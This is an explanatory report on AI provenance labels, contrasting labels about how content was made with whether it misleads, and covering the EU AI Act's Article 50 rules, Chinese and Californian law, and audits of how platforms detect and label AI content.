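# AI Provenance Labels and What They Leave Out: How Something Was Made versus Whether It Misleads

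## What an AI label says and what its reader wants to know

An AI provenance label is a notice that an AI system made or changed something, or is acting where one might expect a person. "Provenance" means the record of where something came from and how people or machines made or changed it. Social media platforms put "AI-generated" under pictures and videos, programmers write "AI-assisted" on changes to shared code, and some companies' web-browsing software sends websites a signal that it is an automated agent. Meta, Google and TikTok all have labelling programmes, and the European Union's AI Act and a 2024 California law require labels for some content, each with its own definitions.

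In Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, 71% favoured compulsory AI labels and 6% opposed them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, an article on a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 76% think it extremely or very important to know whether AI or people made a picture, video or text. Only 12% feel confident that they could tell the difference.

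A newspaper might report a real flood and, having no photograph of it, run a generated image labeled "AI-generated". Someone else might post an unlabeled real photograph of a crowd with a caption that falsely places the crowd at a protest in another country. The newspaper's readers would correctly believe that the flood happened, though they would have only a vague idea of how it looked. The crowd photograph would leave people with a false belief, but anyone who used the label to decide which post to trust would choose that one.

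The crowd photograph resembles a real case. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) gathers fact-checks from a network of organisations across Europe. Its *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) lists, among the false stories of June 2026, images and videos that people shared as protests in Albania against a property development. Some of the footage showed gatherings of fans in Poland and Spain. No AI was needed to mislead people this way, so a rule about AI would not have applied.

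There are three questions to ask about an item: how it was made (process), whether it will give its reader a false belief (harm), and whether anyone intended that (intent). *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), separates process and harm as two different goals for a labelling programme. It calls the second goal "impact-based"; the same group later used "harm-based", which has remained in use.

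*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several labels in survey experiments. A process label told people that an image was "generated using artificial intelligence", a harm label told them that it "could mislead people", and a hybrid label told them both. Only the harm label would fit the crowd photograph, and only the process label would fit the newspaper's flood picture.

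### Four combinations

If one crosses process with harm, every item falls into one of four groups. The 2023 brief gives examples of each:

| | AI made or altered it | No AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A generated video of events that never happened; a picture with one person's face swapped for another's | Real footage that someone spliced to take it out of context; a real image with a false caption |
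| **Not misleading** | Digital art from a text prompt; a family photo from which AI removed strangers in the background | A drawing on a touchscreen; a photo with its brightness adjusted |

Even if platforms applied it perfectly, a process label would mark only AI-made content. An AI-generated depiction of a fabricated event would get the same label as a family photo tidied with AI, and a miscaptioned image made without AI would get none. A harm label covers misleading content, whatever tool the maker used. A hybrid label covers only content that is both AI-made and misleading.

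Actual cases are messier than the table. In late 2026, a photo of the American congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father was found to carry an AI watermark, which led to questions about whether AI had invented the scene. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that the scene was real and that the watermark came from edits made to protect the family's privacy. The watermark correctly showed that the photo had been edited, but it was a poor guide to whether the two men had watched the game.

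During the Paris protests of October 2026, a composite image circulated of a woman holding a "Refugees welcome here" sign in front of a looted shop. Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) identifies it as a 2016 London photograph that someone had altered with AI. The label "AI-altered" would be correct, but it would not tell readers that the woman had stood in another city ten years earlier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) covers an AI-generated image that illustrated an unconfirmed robbery. Labelling that image as AI-generated would not tell readers whether anyone robbed the couple, which is probably what most of them wanted to know. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, notes more generally that AI media often accompany claims that may be true or false, and that people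 can mistake a label on the media for a judgment of the claim.

Most misleading content appears to involve no AI, judging by fact-checkers' counts. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) counts 1,525 fact-checking articles from the EU and Norway in September 2026, of which 235, or 15%, concerned content created or manipulated with AI. The share was also 15% in June. EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026) put it at 16% in December 2025, a record at the time. Even if platforms had labelled every AI item in September, the content in the other 1,290 articles would have carried no AI label. These counts are only a rough guide, because fact-checkers choose what to check and an article count doesn't measure how many people saw each item.

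*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) found a smaller share on the social network X. It examined 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system, and classified about 5% as containing AI-generated content. That figure is uncertain because a language model classified the posts, mostly from the text of the notes. When three research assistants reviewed 400 of the posts, they rated 22% of those the model had classified as AI-free as AI-generated. Applying their ratings to the whole collection would put the share near a quarter, though the assistants often disagreed with one another. AI posts were also more likely to go viral, so they made up a larger share of what people saw than of what people posted. Even if the share were a quarter,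 a process label would not cover most of the misleading posts.

These counts give the share of misleading items that involve AI, not the share of AI items that mislead. There is less evidence on the second share. Wittenberg and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper that much of the AI content in circulation serves entertainment and creative expression and has little capacity to deceive many people. If that is right, a process label used as a warning would miss most misleading items and mark many that don't mislead.

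The boundary of the AI column is also unclear. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"? (2026)* gives beauty filters, AI-written captions and extended backgrounds as borderline cases, and argues that what matters is whether AI materially changes what the content communicates. Leibowicz (2024) recounts in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared in 2024 on photographs whose owners had made only minor edits, such as widening a background. After they complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" and suggested it would take the amount of AI editing into account. Leibowicz, who works on media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI, doubts that the amount of editing is the right measure. A real speech in which AI has replaced one word with an obscenity is almost entirely authentic, but it could still badly misrepresent the speaker.

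### Why label the process at all

Lawmakers and platforms still often label content by how it was made, and the 2023 brief offers three reasons. Openness about where content comes from may be valuable in itself. Working out how an item was made may be easier and less contentious than ruling on whether it is true. People who distrust fact-checkers may also accept a neutral-sounding notice more readily than a verdict.

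*Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, from the American privacy group EPIC, points out that a record of origin lets a copyright holder trace an infringing work to its source, or helps a defamed person prove to a judge that a video is fake. It also says bluntly that disclosure does nothing to correct inaccurate information. In *Something AI Should Tell You*, the philosopher Fisher (2024) goes further than EPIC, arguing that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content.

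The second reason is partly political. Leibowicz suggests that policymakers rely on the method of manipulation as a proxy for its meaning because they do not want a few social media companies deciding what is misleading. That worry is reasonable, but the fact-checkers' counts suggest that the method is only a rough proxy.

Wittenberg and colleagues argue in the brief that a process label, which tells readers how a post was made, should have a neutral tone and should probably not change how widely a platform's algorithm shows the post, since the post may be harmless or even useful. A label for false or misleading content can reasonably sound negative, and the platform might also show the post to fewer people. A platform that has not decided which kind of label it is using is liable to give a post the wrong treatment, for instance by showing digital art to fewer people because an AI tool made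 it.

### Harm is not intent

Whoever applies a harm label has to judge what an ordinary viewer who sees the item with its caption is likely to believe. The maker's intent is a separate question, because a crude fake meant to mislead may fool nobody, and satire can do harm without any intent to mislead. In November 2026, Lead Stories fact-checked an invented photograph of a well-known person, which an account known for satire had posted with a caption in the style of celebrity gossip. A detection service put the likelihood that AI made the picture at 99.9%, but nothing in the image could settle whether the account expected anyone to believe it.

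Intent is hard to judge because an item looks the same whatever its purpose. The purpose can also change as people share it. One person makes a joke, another passes it off as news, and a third shares it in good faith, but the file stays the same. Some makers may not care what anyone believes. EDMO's account of September 2026 includes AI videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet, and its researchers say only that people "likely" shared them for money. Better evidence would have to come from outside the content, from messages, payments or an account's history, which someone scrolling past doesn't have. Asking makers to declare their purpose doesn't help, because those with something to hide won't do it.

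Readers may still form a view about intent. In their 2025 experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues asked people about the posts, not the posters, but they suggest that labels may also change how people see a poster by leading them to guess at that person's intentions.

### What people take the words to mean

Whether people take a label to describe how content was made or whether it misleads depends partly on the label's wording. Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand studied this in 2023 with more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Eastwood describes the study in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an article from MIT's business school. Each participant got one of nine terms at random: "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated", "artificial", "synthetic", "deepfake", "manipulated", "not real" or "edited". They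 then read descriptions of 20 types of content, which varied in how they were made and whether they could mislead, and judged whether the term applied to each.

Participants most closely associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with content that involved AI, whether or not it was misleading. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not it involved AI. They did not closely associate "edited", "synthetic" or "not real" with either. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore shifted people's attention from deception to the use of AI. Age, gender, education and familiarity with AI made little difference. Language mattered for one word, "artificial", which Chinese speakers took to mean made by a human, while it suggested automation to speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese.

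The survey's result for "deepfake" and "manipulated" doesn't quite show that people associate these terms with intent. The survey varied the potential to mislead, but some of its descriptions seem to have included a purpose as well. The brief's examples include an image with an inaccurate caption "to misrepresent the presented content", and a participant who called that "manipulated" could have been reacting to the effect, the purpose or both. *That's another doom I haven't thought about (2025)*, a user study of labels on images, nevertheless summarises earlier work on label terms as showing that people consider such content intentionally misleading.

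The 2023 brief also complicates the split between terms, because participants reported that labels of either kind would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place. People can know that "AI generated" describes a process and still trust the content less, and later experiments on belief support this. This weakens the brief's suggestion that process labels are attractive because they sound neutral. Zier and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Labeling AI-Generated News Content*, raise a related worry that in journalism, what an editor means by a label may not match what the audience expects from it.

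### Code and software agents

The same gap exists in software as in pictures and news. A programmer who proposes a change to a shared program may mark it "AI-assisted", which is a process label. The reviewer wants to know whether the code works, whether it opens a security hole, and whether the person submitting it understands it well enough to fix it next year. The reviewer can't tell these things from the label alone, because people also write dangerous code by hand and AI tools write a lot of code that works.

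An agent identifier, a signal or credential that shows a website or a person that an AI agent is acting, has a similar limit. A shop may learn from it that software is placing an order, but the shop would also like to know on whose behalf, with what permission, and who pays if the order is a mistake. Some identifiers include part of that information, and others include none. Knowing that the buyer is an agent also doesn't settle whether the order is legitimate, since an agent that openly identifies itself may be buying groceries for its owner and a human buyer may be using a stolen card. Leibowicz expected in 2024 that agents would soon be hard to tell from people online, and proposed that policymakers also work on a way for users to show that they are real people without giving up their privacy or anonymity.

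## Which content the law requires to be labelled

A law can require AI labels based on how content was made or on what it is likely to make people believe. The European Union's AI Act uses both tests, in different places. Its labelling rules are in Article 50, and the European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text, including the July 2026 amendments.

Two parts of Article 50 deal with content. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems ("providers" in the Act) to put a machine-readable mark in the output. Article 50(4) requires organisations and professionals who use such systems ("deployers") to openly disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. A company that builds its own image generator and publishes the pictures is both. Article 50 also requires chatbots and agents to let people know they are dealing with an AI.

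The article is short and leaves a lot open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, fill many of the gaps with worked examples. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably rely on them.

### Marks for software to read

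The duty to mark content under Article 50(2) depends almost entirely on how the content was made, and generally not on its subject or whether it is true. An AI-generated dragon needs a mark just as a fabricated news clip does. The duty covers images, audio, video and text, including items that mix human and AI work. Providers must also give people a way to detect the mark.

The European Commission states that this duty concerns how content was made and its artificial origin, not who created it. Providers don't have to keep an item's full edit history, and they should not process information about its creator for the purpose of marking. A file can therefore comply with the law without naming anyone responsible for it.

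Under the main exceptions, providers don't have to mark output when their system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include spellchecking, translation, noise reduction, minor colour correction, red-eye removal and blurring faces. But summarising a text requires a mark, as does replacing a face, changing someone's skin colour or body shape, or removing a person from a picture in a way that changes its meaning.

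In these cases, the requirement depends mostly on whether the edit changes the message, and less on how much AI was used. The one-word change to a speech in Leibowicz's example would need a mark, while the privacy blurring in Ro Khanna's football photo probably would not.

The European Commission excludes some AI output from the EU's marking duty, including very short text such as single words and image captions, messages that pass only between machines, and some technical material that stays inside a company. It also excludes source code and comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to help people recognise synthetic content and avoid deception, whereas code is there for a computer to run. Programmers also read each other's code, so they may encounter AI-generated code that carries no mark.

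### What counts as a deepfake

The visible label required by Article 50(4) applies more narrowly. The Act counts a picture, recording or video as a deepfake if someone made or altered it with AI, it looks or sounds like something that exists, such as a person, place or event, and it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Deployers therefore have to consider both how they made an item and how it will appear to its audience.

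The European Commission interprets "existing" to cover any subject that could plausibly exist or have existed, even if it is not a real person or event. A realistic crowd of invented people would qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice debating cheese would not. The law firm Reed Smith notes that this is considerably broader than the everyday meaning of "deep fake", and that parts of the tech industry had hoped for a narrower reading.

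The Commission also separates "authentic" from "truthful". Content is authentic if its source or method of creation is what it appears to be, and truthful if what it depicts is correct. Falsely appearing to be either is enough to meet this part of the deepfake definition. One listed example of a deepfake is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The results may be real and the executive may have approved every word, but employees might still believe they are watching a recording. A newspaper's AI picture of a real flood would also count if readers might take it for a photograph.

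The legal idea of false appearance is therefore wider than the harm that a harm label describes, because a mistaken belief about how an image was made is enough. It is also narrower, because it applies only when AI was involved. The trigger resembles that of a hybrid label, but deployers only have to give a process label. They must disclose that the content is "artificially generated or manipulated", so the executive's greeting and a fabricated bombing could carry identical labels.

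Deployers apply the test by considering the whole setting, including the audience they can reasonably foresee. If children or older people with little experience of AI are likely to see the item, it can count as a deepfake if those viewers would take it as real, even if others wouldn't. Ordinary special effects in a film usually aren't deepfakes, because cinema audiences don't expect them to be authentic, but a digital replica of a dead actor is. Small edits such as removing a passer-by generally don't create a deepfake, though the Commission is stricter about substantial changes to the background of journalistic images.

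The European Commission says the test for whether content must be labelled is objective and doesn't require an intention to mislead. An advertiser who expected everyone to recognise a product image as AI-generated could still break the rules by leaving it unlabelled. Regulators therefore don't have to prove a state of mind, but the label doesn't show why the content was made, and an honest illustrator and a fraudster have to display the same words.

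The rules do take other kinds of purpose into account. When a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in a film's opening or closing credits. The Commission describes satire as work intended to criticise society or public figures through humour, but the satire must also be evident to the people who see it. The invented celebrity photograph that a satirical account posted with a gossip-style caption might well fail that condition. When a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rules apply.

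### AI text and the editor's exemption

A separate rule in Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission takes these matters to include politics, public health, justice, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may reasonably debate. The rule covers an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked for it.

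Unlike the deepfake rule, the text rule does not depend on whether the content gives a false appearance. A weather service must label even an accurate AI-written storm warning, unless a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it.

The standard for review is fairly demanding on paper. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance, including at least checking the facts. A grammar correction, a quick approval, or a check by a second AI system is not enough. If an editor signs off on an article and somebody then uses AI to rewrite part of it, the publisher loses the exemption.

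This exemption depends on whether somebody takes responsibility for the article, not on how it was made or whether it misleads. A reviewed article may consist almost entirely of AI-written sentences and may contain an error that the reviewer missed, yet it needs no label. That seems reasonable for readers who mostly want to know whom to blame, but the missing label doesn't show how the article was made. Even the responsible person's name may be hard to find, since publishers can put it in a website's terms and conditions.

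Publishers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice and rely on the exemption must describe their review process, but they don't have to document the review of each text. An outsider who suspects that nobody really read an article would have a hard time proving it.

Deepfakes have no equivalent exemption. An editor who checks an AI-written report on a flood can publish it without a label, but must label the AI-generated picture beside it, however carefully the newsroom checked it against the facts.

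### The code of practice and its icons

The law sets out what deployers must disclose but does not prescribe a particular label. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives that detail. Six independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the law, and can expect more questions from regulators.

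Providers who sign generally commit to marking content with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Deployers commit to a visible icon or label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". Viewers must be able to notice it at first exposure, without clicking on anything. In a video, it should appear at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at intervals, so that people who join late or see only a clip don't miss it. Audio deepfakes begin with a short spoken disclaimer.

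The EU offers three free icons. One reads "AI generated", for content that is fully AI-made, and another reads "AI modified", for content that AI has partly changed. The third reads only "AI", and publishers can add further information to it. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people in user tests in several member states noticed designs with explicit words more readily and found them clearer. They give no figures in the Code but promise that the study will follow.

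A real photograph with a swapped face and a real street scene with an added fire engine would carry the same "Modified" icon, although the first could ruin someone's reputation. The Code encourages but does not require publishers to add a second layer that people can open to see what AI changed, for instance that it altered a face.

The drafters say the label is meant to inform people about artificial origin and is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". The European Commission, however, justifies Article 50 as a way to reduce deception, fraud and misinformation. The two positions are compatible if knowing that a picture is artificial helps people avoid being fooled by it. The law rests largely on the assumption that it does, which experiments can test.

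### Who has to comply, and since when

The duties under Article 50(4) apply only to deployers, a category that excludes individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission says this exclusion covers even someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The company behind the AI tool must still mark the file, but the person posting it has no duty under the Act to add a visible label unless they regularly earn money from the activity or do it as part of a job.

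Social media platforms are not deployers when they only carry what other people made. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce serious risks from their services. It lists prominent marking of realistic fakes as one way to do this, and the Commission notes that this covers fakes whether or not they were made with AI.

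The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. From that day deployers had to label deepfakes and unreviewed AI text on public matters, and providers had to mark the output of any newly launched system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Legal scholar Luiza Jarovsky noted the deadline in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

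Nobody has to label older deepfakes retroactively. For text, the publication date counts, so a newspaper that generated an article in July and published it in September had to label it unless an editor had reviewed it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

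### Four items under the EU rules

The table shows how the two duties apply to four items that people might come across online.

| Item | Hidden mark from the AI provider | Visible label from the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic AI video of a battle that never took place | Required | Required, if the publisher made it professionally |
| An article on a public matter that AI drafted and an editor checked | Required for the AI draft | Not required |
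| A portrait that a photographer retouched with AI | Depends on the edits | Depends on how viewers would see the result |
| A real photograph with a false caption | Not required | Not required |

The war video's content is the easiest to classify, but the case is the hardest in practice. A news site that generated the video must label it. So must a content farm that makes a living from such clips, even one outside the EU, if it posts them on the open internet. Collecting a fine from a farm outside the EU may be difficult, however. A teenager who made the same video for fun has no duty to label it, and neither does an ordinary user who passes it on. Many videos spread through people like these, so viewers may well see an unlabelled war deepfake even though nobody has broken Article 50.

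The article needs no visible label if the editor properly reviewed it, but it does need one if the editor only fixed commas. The facts in the article could be the same in both cases.

Removing red-eye from the portrait or correcting its colour is standard editing, and neither duty applies. Slimming the sitter's body or lightening the skin is on the Commission's list of changes that require a mark. Such changes may also make the portrait a deepfake, depending on the setting. The Commission treats cosmetic adjustments as usually minor, but its examples of deepfakes include AI images that make an advertised product look better than it is. These examples suggest that a smoothed face is more likely to count as a deepfake in an advertisement for skin cream than on a company's staff page, though lawyers could reasonably disagree about where the line falls.

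The photograph with the false caption is the only one of the four that is certain to mislead, and the law doesn't require a label for it. No AI system made or changed it, so Article 50 doesn't apply. It probably falls outside the Digital Services Act's marking measure too, because the picture is neither generated nor manipulated. If a professional publisher had used AI to write the caption, the publisher might have to label the caption as AI text. Readers would then know that AI wrote the caption, but not that it was false. Judging by the fact-checkers' counts, most misleading items are probably in a similar position.

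### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and reach further than the EU rules. They cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, with no exemption for text that an editor has reviewed. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for services that could confuse the public, add a visible one. Users who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check uploads and label AI content. A platform that finds traces of AI but no declaration marks the item as suspected AI content.

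The Chinese rules also forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, hide or forge labels. The ban on forging protects human work, because putting a false AI label on a genuine photograph to discredit it would break the rules. Article 50 of the EU's Act has no matching ban, so wrongly labelling a real video as AI-made would be illegal there only under some other law, such as one on defamation.

California's AI Transparency Act, adopted in 2024, is narrower. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, and it covers images, video and audio but not text. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider and the system, offer a free tool for detecting it, and give users the option of adding a visible label. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same as the EU's. The requirements apply whether or not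 content falsely appears authentic, and someone who wants to deceive can decline the visible label. Other American states have laws on election deepfakes and deceptive media, some of which depend on intent.

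## How labels are attached, and which items they miss

A platform has to identify posts that contain AI content before it can label them. It can ask the person posting, read a record stored in the file, look for a hidden watermark, or run a classifier, a program that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. The largest platforms combine several of these methods, but a lot of AI content still gets past all of them.

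### Asking the maker

The simplest method is a question in the upload form. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators have to state whether a video is realistic and was generated or meaningfully altered with AI. If they answer yes, YouTube adds a label.

The creator knows how the video was made, so an honest answer can be better evidence than anything software could infer later. But the method misses videos from people who forget or don't know the rule, and people who want to deceive have a reason to answer no. False alarms are probably rarer, though a cautious creator might declare a real video because AI cleaned up the background.

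Platforms also have different disclosure rules. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. TikTok required creators to disclose AI-generated or significantly edited content that showed realistic scenes or people. Instagram required disclosure for realistic video and audio but not for images, and X offered creators an optional label.

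Creators used to apply nearly all the AI labels, at least on TikTok. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, found that creators had applied the labels on all but one of the labelled TikTok videos in its June 2025 sample. In a sample of 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, creators had applied only 37% of the AI labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram.

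### Reading the file's metadata

Content Credentials, the standard run by an industry coalition called C2PA, adds a signed record to a file's metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture or sound. The record may list the camera, editing software or AI system that produced the file, and the signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the record. The platform reads the record and applies a label if it lists an AI generator. Readers can sometimes see the record too. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains that selecting a "CR" badge on LinkedIn shows the software or camera used, the creation date and the organisation that issued the record.

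There is also a simpler, unsigned field maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for the news industry. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a mismatch in March 2026 between how image generators recorded a file's origin and which records platforms could read. Meta's image generator used the plain field, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA record, each following a different version of the specification. Instagram seemed to read only the plain field and LinkedIn only the C2PA record. Pinterest read both, but it could interpret OpenAI's version and not Google's. A file with a correct record of its origin could therefore be labeled on one platform and not on another.

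A more basic problem is that some files arrive with no record. Some AI tools never add one, and platforms often discard records when they process uploads. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one clip made with OpenAI's video tool Sora to eight platforms. The clip's record included the words "Created using Generative AI". All eight platforms dropped the record, and only YouTube gave viewers any disclosure, in a description they had to click to open. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September 2026 that platforms were still stripping most of these signals, although TikTok consistently added its own record to posts it had labelled. If someone downloads an AI clip from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may have no record to read.

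When metadata leads to a false alarm, the metadata itself is usually accurate. It may correctly show that an AI tool was used on a photograph, but the platform may then apply a label that suggests AI generated the whole scene.

### Looking for a watermark

An invisible watermark is a pattern that an AI tool adds to the pixels or sound as it generates them. People don't notice it, but the matching detector can check a file for that particular mark. Because the mark is in the picture itself, it tends to last longer than metadata. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts again, most other signals were gone, but the free checking tools from Google and OpenAI could still detect their marks. A year earlier, according to the Washington Post, neither company's detector was open to the public.

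A watermark detector misses content from any tool that doesn't use its watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files with ten popular tools, and only four files contained SynthID, Google's watermark. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

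The typical false alarm is a real photograph that someone edited slightly with an AI tool, such as Ro Khanna's football picture.

Some tools also add a visible mark. According to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), Sora and Google's Veo both did this. Such marks reach viewers even if the platform does nothing, but viewers have to recognise them. Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts, of which 31 carried a visible mark or a written notice. In 14 of those 31, it was only a small Gemini sign in the corner.

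### Guessing from the content

A classifier learns from examples of real and AI-made content. It gives a picture or video a score, and the platform chooses the score at which it applies a label. A lower threshold catches more AI content but also labels more real footage. A classifier is the only one of these methods that can work when the maker doesn't disclose the use of AI and the file has no marks, but it's also the only one whose result is an estimate. It is likely to miss output from a new or unusually realistic generator, and it may flag real footage that looks artificial, such as a heavily filtered portrait.

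YouTube started using this approach on a large scale in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, YouTube automatically labels a video if the creator doesn't specify whether they used AI and YouTube's "internal signals" detect significant photorealistic AI use. YouTube doesn't explain what the signals are. It also moved the label for realistic AI content to a more prominent place, directly below the player for long videos and over the picture for Shorts, its short vertical videos. The label doesn't affect whether YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

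Creators who think the classifier got it wrong can change the disclosure themselves, unless they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or its C2PA record indicates that it is fully AI-generated. In those two cases, YouTube has stronger evidence than the classifier's guess. This is a sensible protection against false alarms, but YouTube's announcement doesn't mention any check on these corrections, so creators could presumably remove correct labels too.

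Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Shorts posted from July 2026 onwards were much more likely to be labelled, and suggest that YouTube's new system may be the reason. In their upload test, YouTube labelled a clip from the video tool Luma in which they could find no machine-readable signal. It missed one clip from OpenAI and one from Grok, X's AI model, although both had valid Content Credentials.

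### How much editing counts

All four methods raise the question of how much AI editing makes something "AI-generated". Meta faced this question in 2024, when photographers found its "Made with AI" label on their lightly edited pictures.

Meta introduced the label that May and applied it whenever its systems found a standard AI signal in a file. The photographers' pictures got it because retouching tools had added these signals, according to Meta, as quoted by Fast Company Middle East. The systems had correctly detected AI editing, but Meta labeled the pictures "Made with AI", which many people would take to mean that they were not photographs.

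Meta's switch to "AI info" in July 2024 did not change which pictures got the label, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) points out, so a retouched portrait and a fully generated one still carried the same label in the feed. Instagram revised the system again that September. According to Meta's help page as of early 2026, the label appeared on the post if the signals indicated that AI had created the item, but the information was in the post's options menu if they indicated that AI had only modified it.

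This was fairer to photographers, but it might have put the notice for a swapped face in the same menu as the notice for a resized holiday photo.

Meta's current rules, announced on 2 December 2026, put more weight on realism. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that creators must now disclose photorealistic images, as well as video and audio, if people could reasonably mistake them for authentic recordings. Minor AI edits and obviously stylised work such as cartoons are exempt. When Meta detects an undisclosed post, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post until the creator labels it or wins an appeal. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that the rules also apply to Facebook and that accounts that repeatedly break them will lose recommendations.

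If Meta's systems misjudge whether a photo was made with AI, the photographer can now lose part of their audience, at least until the appeal. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", in a statement quoted in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Even specialists disagree about how to classify posts. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, three of the researchers refined detailed coding rules over several rounds and then classified posts in pairs. They disagreed on about one post in six when judging whether AI or similar tools had generated or manipulated it, and on about the same share when judging whether it was a deepfake. They settled these cases by discussion, which is hardly an option for a platform that handles millions of uploads a day.

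### What the audits found

An auditor can test a platform by uploading AI content and counting the labels that appear. Because the auditor knows every item is AI-made, each unlabeled item counts as a miss.

In 2025, Indicator tested whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube would label 516 AI-generated posts. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has since criticised Meta for the same kind of inconsistency.

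Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller one with more tools on 21 September 2026.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026: over 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026: 17 files from ten tools |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
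| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% looks like a real improvement. In September it labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used, so it may have begun to read C2PA records. But the test used only 17 files from a single account, and the mix of tools affects the result. Indicator also found that the result depended partly on the device it used for uploading.

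In September the platforms together labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses, yet it left four files with valid C2PA records unlabelled.

These tests are probably the easy case, because the files came straight from the generator with their marks intact. Content in people's feeds may have passed through several apps and editing programs first. To measure how often labels miss that content, auditors have to sample real posts and judge for themselves which ones AI made.

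In June 2025, AI Forensics checked whether AI content in top search results had labels. On TikTok, 58% of the AI content in its first collection and 41% in its second had no label. On Instagram, 77% had no label, but that figure comes from just 13 posts.

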